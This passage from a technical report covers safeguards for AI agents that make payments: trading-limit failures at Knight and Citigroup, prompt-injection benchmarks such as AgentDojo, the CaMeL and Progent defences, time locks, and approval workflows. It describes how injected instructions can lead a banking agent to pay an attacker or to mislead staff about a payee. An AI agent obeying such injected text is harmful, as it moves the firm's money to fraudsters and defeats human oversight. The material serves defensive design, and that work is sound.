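Knight's surplus trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

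Staff had several chances to notice the fault. Knight's systems sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, starting about an hour and a half ahead, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in the account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made them fail in the same way as the eighth. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

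Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

At the packaging firm, a similar fault would turn one approved payment of $4,000 into thousands of payments after the policy engine had finished its checks. On a blockchain, the signer and the nonce would prevent this, but a connection to a bank might not have that protection. The last program before the bank should therefore keep its own running total and stop when that total reaches the limit, without waiting for a person to step in.

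### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for a dollar value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced what happened to these orders in its *Final Notice* (2024).

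The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that relied on a price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of -1. The screen showed -58,000,000, as the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct value.

| Check | What happened | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock | The system cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
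| Soft blocks at $100 million in total, and at $50 million or 30% of average daily volume per stock | The trader overrode all the warnings | None |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry to the trading system | The system rejected 7 orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks during trading | The system suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
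| Staff watching for alerts | They didn't connect the alerts with a mistake in time | None |

The trader found the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, several European indices had briefly dropped, and the bank had lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been much larger if the trading program hadn't been spreading the sales over the whole day. The program had carried out less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it accepted.

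The human monitoring did very little. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, the covering team phoned trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A third team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

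Citigroup had also weakened an automatic check that suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. It had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 15%, the check suspended only $2.4 billion of orders. Citigroup put the threshold back to 5% four days after the incident.

### Blocks and warnings

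Citigroup's hard blocks had a limit of $2 billion for each stock, over 30 times what the trader meant to sell in total. They still stopped more than half the value of the mistaken orders, while the warnings, which had much tighter limits, stopped none of it.

A second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), counted 711 messages in a single pop-up, 65 of them hard blocks (*Final Notice*, 2024). The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override every soft block without scrolling. The trader also accepted the next screen, which showed a total of about $196 billion, so a better pop-up might not have helped.

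A warning only works if the person who made the mistake recognizes it, whereas a block works whatever that person believes. In this case, the trader had looked at the order and believed it was for $58 million.

The $100 million limit on the whole basket triggered the most relevant warning, but the warning left out the most important number, the basket's value. The system couldn't calculate it without market data, so the message reported only that the value couldn't be found. Missing data should be a reason to stop an automatic payment, as with the missing `already_paid` field in the Cedar example.

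Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup added a $4 billion block in London 11 days after the incident and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

Even $4 billion is about 70 times the intended trade, so the new block catches only enormous mistakes. A trading desk needs room for unusually large orders, but the packaging firm's agent does a much narrower job, so the firm can set limits close to the size of its normal payments.

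An escalation in the firm's design is closer to a block than to a warning. A $9,000 request waits until a person approves it, and the agent that made the request can't dismiss the escalation. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, recommends something similar for soft blocks in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Staff should follow written steps before they release an order and record why they released it, and a supervisor should separately check their reasons. These checks don't help much if people approve requests out of habit.

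Hard blocks can also do damage. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that it could move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. According to the PRA, Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares. They found out about the rejected sale only after the close. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

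The exchange's limit worked as intended on each order, but the two orders were safe only if both went through. An agent that pays suppliers will rarely have this problem. For an agent that trades, the policy engine should treat linked transactions as a single request and allow or stop them together.

None of this shows how often fixed rules work, because regulators investigate failures, not mistaken orders that a limit rejects. The Knight and Citigroup cases were also accidents, whereas an attacker who knew about the $2 billion limit could have kept every order just below it.

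The cases do show where the checks failed. Knight's limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and Citigroup's London desk lacked a block that New York already had. Such gaps are still common enough for FINRA to warn about them 15 years after the SEC adopted the rule. Its list of recent failings includes unreasonable limits, order types that skip the price checks, and separate control systems whose totals nobody combines. Some brokers raised limits during the day without approval or a written reason, or had no way to ensure temporary increases ended. Others let an exchange set their limits.

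### AgentDojo and its banking tasks

Neither case involved software that could follow a stranger's instructions. The main evidence on software that can do this comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a popular one that gives an agent a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank to work in.

The bank has 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. The attacker has nine possible goals, one of which is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark hides the attacker's instruction in material that an outsider could plausibly have written and that the agent will read while doing the task. Combining each task with each goal gives 144 tests for the bank, and there are 629 across all four settings.

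An ordinary program judges each test by comparing the state of the accounts before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

They measure the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes correctly under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate, which is the share of tests in which the attacker gets what he wants. The attack success rate means little without the other two, since a defence that blocked every payment would reduce it to zero.

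The original results are now mainly of historical interest. The best models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the attacks worked on the best of them less than 25% of the time. Adding a separate program that looked for injections reduced the attacks' success rate to 8%. Researchers have since used the same tests to evaluate defences that don't depend on spotting the injection.

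### Defences that enforce rules outside the model

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. One language model turns the user's request into a short program. Another extracts facts from emails and documents but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against fixed rules before each tool call. A rule could, for example, forbid a payment if the account number came from an email. The main drawback is inflexibility. The first model writes the program before the agent has read anything, so the design doesn't suit a request such as "do whatever the email asks", where the steps are in the email.

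Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can handle such requests because its rules may change during the task. It puts a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and restricts how the agent may use it, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, the same kind of program that analyses Cedar rules, checks whether each change would let the agent do more. A change that adds any permission needs approval, while one that only removes permissions takes effect immediately.

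In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent to the user on Slack, so the language model proposes adding the tools for this. The solver classifies the change as an expansion of the agent's permissions, so it waits for approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name, and the limit applies at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model proposes allowing this, the solver classifies the change as another expansion, and the approver can reject it.

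| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful as before. The extra language model takes time and money to run, and someone has to handle the expansions. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, but a task can involve several changes. If each invoice involved ten changes on average (an invented figure), 50 invoices a week would produce about 30 approval requests.

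Progent's guarantee also depends on the approver, which can refuse all expansions, send them to a person or accept them all. Accepting them all would remove the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concern that malicious text in a tool's output might lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but it can't determine whether an expansion is a good idea.

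For the firm, replacing one permitted payee with another should also count as an expansion, because the agent can now send money somewhere new even though the list stays the same length.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests an enforcement layer called APC by simulating an attacker who has taken over the model completely. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the exact call the attacker wants. Without this step, a low attack success rate might only mean that the model ignored the injection. Because the harmful call is always inserted, any improvement over the undefended agent comes from the rules. The firm's loss bound also assumes that the attacker fully controls the model.

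Some of these attacks fail even without a defence, because the inserted call may depend on information the agent hasn't found yet. The researchers therefore still need to measure the attacks' success rate against the undefended agent, which isn't exactly 100%. The method also covers only 609 of the 949 combinations of task and attack used to measure usefulness, because the benchmark doesn't specify a harmful tool call for the rest.

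The results for Sapien and for Sambrook and Sovio's signing checks agree in direction, but their numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the defences because the models, tasks and attacks differ.

### From test accounts to live payments

Real payments are messier than the tests. AgentDojo's bank has only 16 tasks, and its data is made up, partly by language models whose output the researchers checked. The firm's suppliers send scanned invoices, credit notes, part deliveries and bills in the wrong currency. A rule that never interferes with the 16 tasks may interfere quite often with the firm's payments, and if it does, somebody will be tempted to loosen it.

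The researchers also know the tasks when they write the rules. *Bounded Agents* used hand-written rules for its comparison with Progent, and *Extending the Formalism* points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, which is hard to achieve by hand. Citigroup's rules, for example, were incomplete because it had written the right rule for New York nine years earlier but hadn't copied it to London. A benchmark tests rules that researchers have just finished writing, but a firm has to maintain its rules for years.

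Most importantly, the attacks may not be designed to beat the defence being tested. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one attack and fails against another, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks tailored to each defence. With fixed rules, tailoring an attack mostly means looking for a harmful payment that the rules permit. Even the test in *Bounded Agents* doesn't fully cover this, because it inserts the call listed in the benchmark, and an attacker who controlled the model could choose a different one.

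For the same reason, Progent's 1.0% isn't the chance that any given attack will work. An attacker who found a payment the rules allowed could repeat it until he hit a limit, somebody noticed or the rules changed.

A forged bill can lead to a harmful payment that stays within the rules. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the approver allows one transfer. The agent reads the file, and the language model proposes limiting the transfer to the account number in it. This change removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately. If a fraudster wrote the bill, the rules now allow a payment only to the fraudster. Progent's guarantee still holds, because the agent can do less than before. The firm's list of known payees would stop this payment, but not a false invoice from a supplier already on the list.

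Rules on tool calls also don't cover what the agent writes. *Extending the Formalism* notes that Progent does not address attacks on text output. A manipulated agent could tell the purchasing manager that the packaging supplier has changed banks, and she might then update the payee list herself. Mao and colleagues look for such problems by checking, for each pair of parts in an agent's payment system, whether a failure in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing its defences. They found 12 such routes, though some have little direct evidence so far.

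An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much money was lost. If an attacker tries to empty a firm's $200,000 account and the daily limit stops him at $10,000, a test could count the attack as a success, even though the limit saved 95% of the money. A defence that stopped 99 attempts to steal $50 but missed one theft of $200,000 could be rated excellent, because only 1% of attacks succeeded. Mao and colleagues propose an agenda for benchmarks designed for agents' commerce. A firm choosing its limits would benefit most from knowing the dollars lost in each attack and the number of honest payments that the rules held up.

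## Time locks: delaying a payment so that it can be stopped

A false invoice can satisfy every rule and also fool the person who approves it, so the packaging supplier's first payment, for $4,200, had to wait 24 hours after approval. A compulsory wait like this is called a time lock. It gives people or programs time to find the fraud and cancel the payment, but it doesn't detect fraud itself.

### From queue to execution

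The best-known time locks control changes to financial programs on blockchains. At Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, holders of its token vote on changes, and a program called Timelock makes each approved change wait two days. ryanmmmmm (2021), in *timelock*, published a lightly edited copy of the code, which comes down to three functions:

```
queue(action, start):
  require: caller is the administrator
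  require: start >= now + delay
  store hash(action, start)

cancel(action, start):
  require: caller is the administrator
  delete the stored hash

execute(action, start):
  require: caller is the administrator
  require: the hash is stored
  require: start <= now <= start + 14 days
  delete the stored hash, then carry out the action
```

The hash covers the exact action and its start time, so neither can change during the delay. The program deletes the hash before executing the action, so nobody can execute the action twice. The delay must be between 2 and 30 days. Only Timelock itself can change it, so a decision to shorten the delay must first wait for the current delay to pass.

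An action expires 14 days after its wait ends. Without an expiry, somebody could execute a forgotten payment months later, after the firm had already paid the invoice another way. The firm could use a shorter window, such as one day.

Compound's administrator is its voting program, which does all three jobs. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes TimelockController, an open-source program that divides the powers among several roles. The firm could divide them like this:

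| Role | Power | Holder at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Queues an action | The policy engine, once a person has approved |
| Canceller | Removes a waiting action | The purchasing manager and two colleagues |
| Executor | Carries out an action after its wait | The signer |
| Administrator | Grants and removes roles | Nobody directly, since these changes also wait |

In an older version of TimelockController, every proposer can also cancel other proposers' actions. Another version has a separate canceller role, although OpenZeppelin gives it to the first proposers automatically.

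After a cancellation, a proposer can queue the same action again with a new wait. This would be a poor rule for agents, because a manipulated agent could keep resubmitting a payment until nobody cancelled it in time. The firm's policy engine should refuse any repeat of a cancelled payment until a person reopens it.

Time locks can also have weaknesses. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* warns that, in one version, a program must check which time lock an instruction came through. If it accepts any time lock, someone with the right roles can create a new one with no delay and use it. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* reports a critical flaw in TimelockController. As far as the company could tell, no money was at risk in the critical cases.

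### Bitcoin vaults

The firm's 24-hour delay comes before the signer produces a signature, so a thief who has copied the key can skip it. A vault puts the delay after the signature, and the blockchain enforces it.

In 2016, Möser, Eyal and Sirer, in *Bitcoin Covenants*, proposed a vault that works as follows:

1. The owner locks coins in the vault. The vault key can start a withdrawal but can't send the coins straight to a payee.
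2. The withdrawal appears publicly on the blockchain, and the coins stay locked for a set time. The example uses 100 blocks, or about 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual rate.
3. If nobody objects, the payee can then spend the coins.
4. During the wait, the owner can use a recovery key, preferably one kept offline, to redirect the coins to another address. This starts a new wait.

A thief who steals both keys can redirect the coins too, but the owner can then redirect them back. As long as each side responds in time, neither gets the money. Möser and colleagues expect this to discourage theft, because the thief's only option is to offer the owner a share, which means making contact and leaving evidence for the police. The stalemate still hurts a firm that needs the money for wages, and the owner has to keep watching, because failing to respond during even one waiting period would lose everything.

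The proposal needs a new instruction in Bitcoin's script language. Other designs avoid this by signing the permitted transactions in advance and then destroying the means to sign any others, according to Bitcoin Optech, which documents Bitcoin technology. Some designs also let the owner destroy the coins so that the thief gets nothing.

MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* calls the main benefit "reactive security" and says the owner can have a "watchtower" service do the monitoring. On Base, the firm could get a similar effect by writing the delay into the program that controls its account. The delay would then apply to anyone with the key, including the signer.

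### How long the wait has to be

A delay helps only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < delay

A 24-hour delay can be too short even when somebody checks the queue every day. Suppose a colleague checks at 09:00 each day and needs two hours to phone the supplier and decide. If a payment is queued at 10:00 on Tuesday, she first sees it at 09:00 on Wednesday and decides at 11:00, an hour after it has gone out. Any other payment queued between 09:00 and 11:00 would also go out before she decided. To decide on all of them in time, she would need a delay of more than 26 hours or a second check each day.

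Weekends are worse. Suppose the approver had accepted the packaging supplier's first invoice at 18:00 on a Friday:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | The approver accepts the payment, and the wait begins |
| Saturday 18:00 | The wait ends, and the signer releases $4,200 |
| Monday 09:00 | Somebody reads the notice, 39 hours too late |

To give the colleague two hours to decide, a fixed wait would need to be longer than 65 hours to cover this weekend, or 89 hours if Monday were a public holiday. A better rule would hold the payment for at least 24 hours and never release it before 13:00 on the next working day. Friday's payment would then leave on Monday afternoon, and Tuesday's at 13:00 on Wednesday, so the colleague would have time to stop either.

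An attacker who controls the agent can also choose when to file a request. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research plan for the Cardano blockchain's voting system, lists weekends and holidays as times when a harmful proposal might get through because few people vote. The plan suggests studying compulsory notice periods and delays that adjust to turnout. It doesn't yet report how much cheaper an attack becomes at those times.

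The notice has to reach someone through a channel that the agent can't alter. If the agent manages the accounts mailbox, it could be manipulated into deleting the notice. The notice should go to a colleague as well as the approver, because the approver has already decided that the payment is fine.

Cancelling a queued payment can take time too, because on a blockchain the cancellation is itself a transaction that the network has to process. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent's $50,000 trade, where the cancellation must become final before the delay ends. An attacker can make this harder by acting when the network is busy and fees are high, a tactic that *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes for malicious votes.

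*TrustBound* (2026) points out that pausing the agent may not stop a payment that is already in a payment provider's queue. The firm's staff should therefore cancel the queued payment itself and check the ledger to see whether they were in time.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk, a service that issued a token meant to be worth one dollar, lost about $77 million of its users' assets on 17 April 2022 despite a 24-hour delay, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). Holders voted on changes to the program. The security company Halborn explains that an emergency function let them skip the standard process if a proposal was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the vote.

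The attacker submitted malicious proposals and waited. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised the theft as a donation to Ukraine. Beanstalk's developers later said they had found the proposal very strange but hadn't realised an attack was in progress.

After the 24 hours, the attacker took out a flash loan of $1.04 billion in dollar tokens. A borrower has to repay a flash loan within the same transaction, but the tokens briefly gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the vote. The attacker used those votes to approve the proposal and execute it immediately, which emptied the accounts. Blockworks puts the paper loss at about $180 million, including Beanstalk's own tokens, and the attacker's profit at about $75 million.

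Beanstalk's delay came before the vote, when the proposal looked odd but had no support. Once it had the votes, nobody had time to react. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) says that Beanstalk lacked an effective time lock after the vote. At the firm, the 24 hours start after the last approval, so this particular attack wouldn't work.

Researchers had found a related weakness two years earlier in Maker, another service that issues a dollar token. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that they told Maker on 7 February 2020 that an attacker could take over its voting, and on 18 February that flash loans increased the risk. Three days later, Maker switched on a 24-hour delay.

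### When a delay led to a rescue

A delay after a vote gives people time to stop a payment, but somebody must have the power to cancel it and must use that power. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 organisations that let token holders vote on changes and spending. Of the 24 that count votes on the blockchain, nine have no delay before a successful proposal takes effect. The other 15 wait between one and three days.

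The clearest rescue in the study was at Venus, where a majority of votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury. An official with a veto cancelled it, and the money stayed in the treasury. At Aave, another service, nine proposals were cancelled after passing, though not necessarily because they were attacks.

The study also looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of these a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance also had someone with a veto, but that person didn't use it, and the attack succeeded. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much a veto helps.

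In July 2024, Compound had a two-day delay, but nobody had an independent veto. After two failed attempts, a group passed a third proposal by casting 82% of the votes for it in the last 34 minutes of voting. Compound's rules allowed the proposer to cancel the proposal, but anyone else could cancel it only if the proposer's voting power fell too low. Pahari and colleagues report that Compound's voters later gave someone a veto.

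The defenders at Indexed Finance had to improvise. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger and colleagues, 2024) says that the first attacker bought too few tokens, and that the defenders then proposed locking the treasury permanently, which would have left attackers nothing to steal. The organisation later gave control to a group of former contributors.

Sometimes people see a harmful action and don't object. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* describes harmful proposals that passed by overwhelming majorities, one of them unanimously, on platforms with delays. Likewise, a delay won't stop the firm from paying a false invoice if its staff check it twice and believe it both times.

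### Suspicious payments at UK banks

Banks can also delay payments, but usually because a payment looks suspicious rather than under a fixed rule. In the UK, a bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let it hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges the customer incurs as a result.

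The regulations permit these holds but don't require them, and nobody seems to have published figures on how much money they have saved. Their effect would be hard to isolate, because UK banks had to start reimbursing most victims of payment scams in the same month. That gave the banks another reason to stop suspicious payments.

A bank's hold might catch a false invoice. But an agent's own mistake, such as typing $42,000 instead of $4,200, doesn't meet the legal test for a hold, because nobody has committed fraud. When the firm pays in USDC from its own account, no bank handles the transfer, so the firm has to provide any delay itself.

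### What waiting costs

A day's delay does almost no harm to an invoice due in 30 days, unless the agent files the request on day 30. The firm can have the engine warn a person when an invoice's due date is less than three working days away. The firm should also set aside the money for waiting payments, so a $25,000 payment held over a long weekend ties up an eighth of the $200,000 account.

Delaying a trade can cost much more. If an agent queues a sale of 2 ether when the price is $4,000, and the price falls by 5% during the wait, the firm receives $400 less. If the queued trade has a minimum price, it may fail instead, and the agent has to start again. Other traders can also see a trade in a public queue and trade ahead of it. For ordinary trades, limits on amounts and prices are probably a better control than a day's wait.

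The firm could make every payment wait or only some of them:

| Which payments wait | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | An attacker can't avoid the wait | Routine notices hide the unusual one |
| Large ones | Small invoices go out at once | An attacker can split a payment |
| Those to a new payee | Covers most thefts by outsiders | Misses false invoices from known suppliers |

For the firm, a delay is most useful on payments to new payees. An outside thief usually needs to send the money to a new address, and can't avoid the delay by splitting the payment. Delaying every payment would produce a notice for each invoice, and staff might ignore the notices, as Knight's staff ignored messages they didn't expect to matter.

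Software can combine these tests. The code of one agent wallet, listed by Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lets small payments go through at once and delays larger ones. It can also delay payments to unknown payees or require two people to sign them. The default delay is five minutes, with a notice and a chance to veto the payment. That is enough time for another program to check the payment, but a person would have to be watching for the notice.

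That code also shows how a programmer could accidentally remove the delay. For a delayed payment, the policy engine returns "allowed" and the number of seconds to wait. A simplified version of the same function leaves out the number and returns only "allowed", the category and a reason. If the next program reads only "allowed", it may sign immediately. The firm's engine should return "allowed" only after the wait is over.

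If nobody responds, a time-locked payment goes out, whereas a request for approval expires. The firm therefore shouldn't use a delay as an easier substitute for approving large payments. It uses both for new payees.

### Emergency powers and the right to cancel

Some payments can't wait. If a pipe bursts on a Friday evening, a new repair company may want $3,000 before it sends anyone. It would be safer for a person to pay with a company card, outside the agent's system, than to add an emergency button that skips the delay. The button would give a manipulated agent a reason to describe every payment as an emergency. Paying by card is a little less convenient for the firm, but it leaves the agent with no bypass to exploit.

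Beanstalk's emergency function made it quicker to carry out a change. Compound's emergency role, the Pause Guardian, can only stop things. Its holder can switch off four functions, including borrowing and transfers, but can't switch them back on or prevent users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. An attacker who gained this power could cause a nuisance but couldn't use it to take the funds.

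People with the power to act immediately are attractive targets. Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* (2026) describes how attackers posed as a trading firm to gain the trust of people at Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. They met contributors in person and deposited over $1 million of their own. They then obtained the equivalent of a signed blank cheque from Drift's Security Council, which had administrative control. On 1 April 2026 they removed the withdrawal limits and took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

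Emergency powers can also help victims. Later that month, after a theft of about $292 million from Kelp DAO, the Arbitrum network's Security Council froze and moved 30,766 ether of the proceeds without the attackers' keys. But a council that can do this could also move an honest user's money.

Each of the firm's three cancellers should be able to stop a waiting payment alone, because a mistaken cancellation usually leads to a late fee or an apology, while a mistaken payment to a new payee could cost $25,000. No one should be able to release a payment early. The agent can withdraw its own requests but shouldn't be able to cancel anyone else's, or a manipulated agent could stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

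A canceller can still abuse the power. OpenZeppelin warns of a "proposer fight", in which cancellers block actions they dislike, including their own removal. Maple Finance's *Governor Timelock* describes a way to avoid this by letting cancellers stop ordinary actions but not changes to who holds each role. If somebody cancels the payment of a supplier's invoice twice, the firm could have a second person review it. The reviewer could then return the payment to the queue, where it would have to wait out the delay again.

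## Human approval of single payments

In November, the packaging supplier delivers 3,100 boxes and sends an invoice for $6,200. The supplier is a known payee and all the records match, but the agent may pay only up to $5,000 at a time without human approval. The policy engine therefore escalates the request to a person, and the signer does nothing until that person answers.

### Who gets the request, and what they can answer

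In AESP, an escalated request joins a queue with the reason it failed the rules, a level of urgency and a deadline. The owner can approve, reject or modify it, and the signer acts only on an answer the owner has signed. AESP also sends requests from an agent's helpers directly to the owner, so one agent can't approve another's payments.

A firm with several possible approvers needs a rule for choosing one. If the agent could choose, an attacker would have it pick whoever approves fastest. Under Schrock's draft, the policy selects the set of approvers, and the program that checks an approval rejects it if the approvers differ from that set, even if every signature is valid. The firm could send requests to its head of accounts, with a named deputy for holidays. The purchasing manager would be a poor choice because she created the order. She could order from a friend's company and then approve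 the payment.

For the $6,200 invoice, the approver's screen could show:

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pay 6,200.00 USDC to the packaging supplier, with the full address | The payload |
| Known payee, last paid $4,000 | The payee list and the ledger |
| Above the $5,000 limit for payment without a person | The policy engine |
| Ordered 3,100 boxes at $2.00, received 3,100, invoiced $6,200 | The order, delivery record and invoice |
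| "Larger delivery for the holiday season" | The agent (unverified) |

The agent writes only the last line. Schrock requires the approver's software to show such text without links or formatting, in a style visibly different from the payment details, because an attacker may have written it.

The approver needs only two final answers, approve and refuse. AESP's third answer, "modify", is less useful for invoices. If the approver wants to pay only $6,000, she should refuse, and the agent can file a new request.

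A refusal has to be final for that request. Otherwise the agent could take the request to the deputy after the head of accounts refused it. If the agent files a new request for the same invoice, the screen should show the earlier refusal and who made it.

If nobody answers, the request has to expire unpaid. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could file requests on a Friday evening and wait, and every request would go through whenever the notification system broke. Under this rule, an honest supplier will occasionally be paid late.

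The approval deadline should therefore suit the payment. AESP's default is 30 minutes, and Schrock's example allows 15 minutes for two approvers to approve a $2.4 million wire transfer. Those periods may suit a purchase with a seller waiting, but a request to pay an invoice due in 30 days would expire if the approver were away for half an hour. For supplier payments, the end of the next working day seems more sensible.

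### One person enters, another approves

Banks have long divided the work of making a payment in a similar way. One employee, the "maker", enters the payment, and a second, the "checker", releases it. The software doesn't let anyone use one login for both steps. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice, and a typing error goes through only if both people miss it.

The checker should compare the payment with the original invoice or contract. If she compares it with the maker's own notes, she will confirm any mistake in them. For an important field such as the account number, she can retype the value from the original document and let the software compare the two entries, since it's easy to miss a wrong digit when glancing at a long number.

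In the firm's design, the agent is the maker. Meow's *How the Request-to-Spend Model Works* describes a commercial version of this, in which the agent can prepare bank transfers, card payments and invoice payments, but its access key can't execute them. The payments go into a queue, where the account holder approves or rejects each one, and approved payments go out immediately.

Meow suggests giving the agent full autonomy, with spending controls, once its payments are predictable and its approval queue has needed little correction over several reviews. But an approver who has stopped reading the queue will also make few corrections, so the firm should first check whether its approver would notice a bad payment.

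Separating the two jobs doesn't help if the two people conspire or if one person has two logins. Schrock warns about both and adds that signed approvals can at least show afterwards which accounts took part.

### Dynamic linking in European law

If an approval code proves only that the customer was present, a thief who intercepts it could use it for another payment. EU law deals with this through "dynamic linking", which ties the code to one payment.

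The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, traces the rule to Article 97(2) of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which covers remote electronic payments. The details are in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The payment provider must do four things:

1. Make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
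2. Generate a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. Accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Treat the code as invalid if either one changes.

One way to do this is to compute

code = F(secret key, amount, payee, one-time number)

where F is a function that nobody can calculate without the key. If malware changes the payee after the payer has approved, the bank gets a different code from the payment it received and refuses. The law doesn't prescribe this or any other method. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) allow one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs.

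The rule is weaker for a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Somebody asked the EBA how this could technically work for a file with thousands of account numbers. In another question to the EBA, the submitter pointed out that a payer can't practically be made aware of every payee in a large batch.

Read literally, the batch rule also allows amounts to be swapped between payees. If a batch pays $4,000 to one supplier and $1,000 to another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. The firm's own approvals should cover each payee together with its amount, which happens automatically if the approver's signature covers a hash of every payload.

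These rules still apply. Their planned replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, had not passed its final vote when The Paypers published *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Parliament had provisionally scheduled that vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the package would apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

The rule probably doesn't cover the firm's USDC payments, since the firm signs them itself and no payment provider asks it for a code. Like the code, the hash that the engine stores with each approval stops anyone from reusing that approval for a different payment, but it doesn't prevent an approver from misunderstanding the payment.

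### Citibank and the Revlon loan, August 2020

Three people at Citibank approved a mistaken payment that went out on 11 August 2020. The bank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), Citibank had instructions to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of Revlon's debts. It also repaid the loan itself, about three years early, and sent out roughly $900 million in all.

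The trial court's decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), explains how this happened. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, couldn't easily pay the interest as the restructuring required. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

To keep the principal inside the bank, Flexcube needed an internal account in three fields, labelled "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND". Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* reproduces the screen, on which the user had entered the account next to "PRINCIPAL" but left the other two fields blank. The "PRINCIPAL" entry looks like a clear instruction to keep the money inside the bank.

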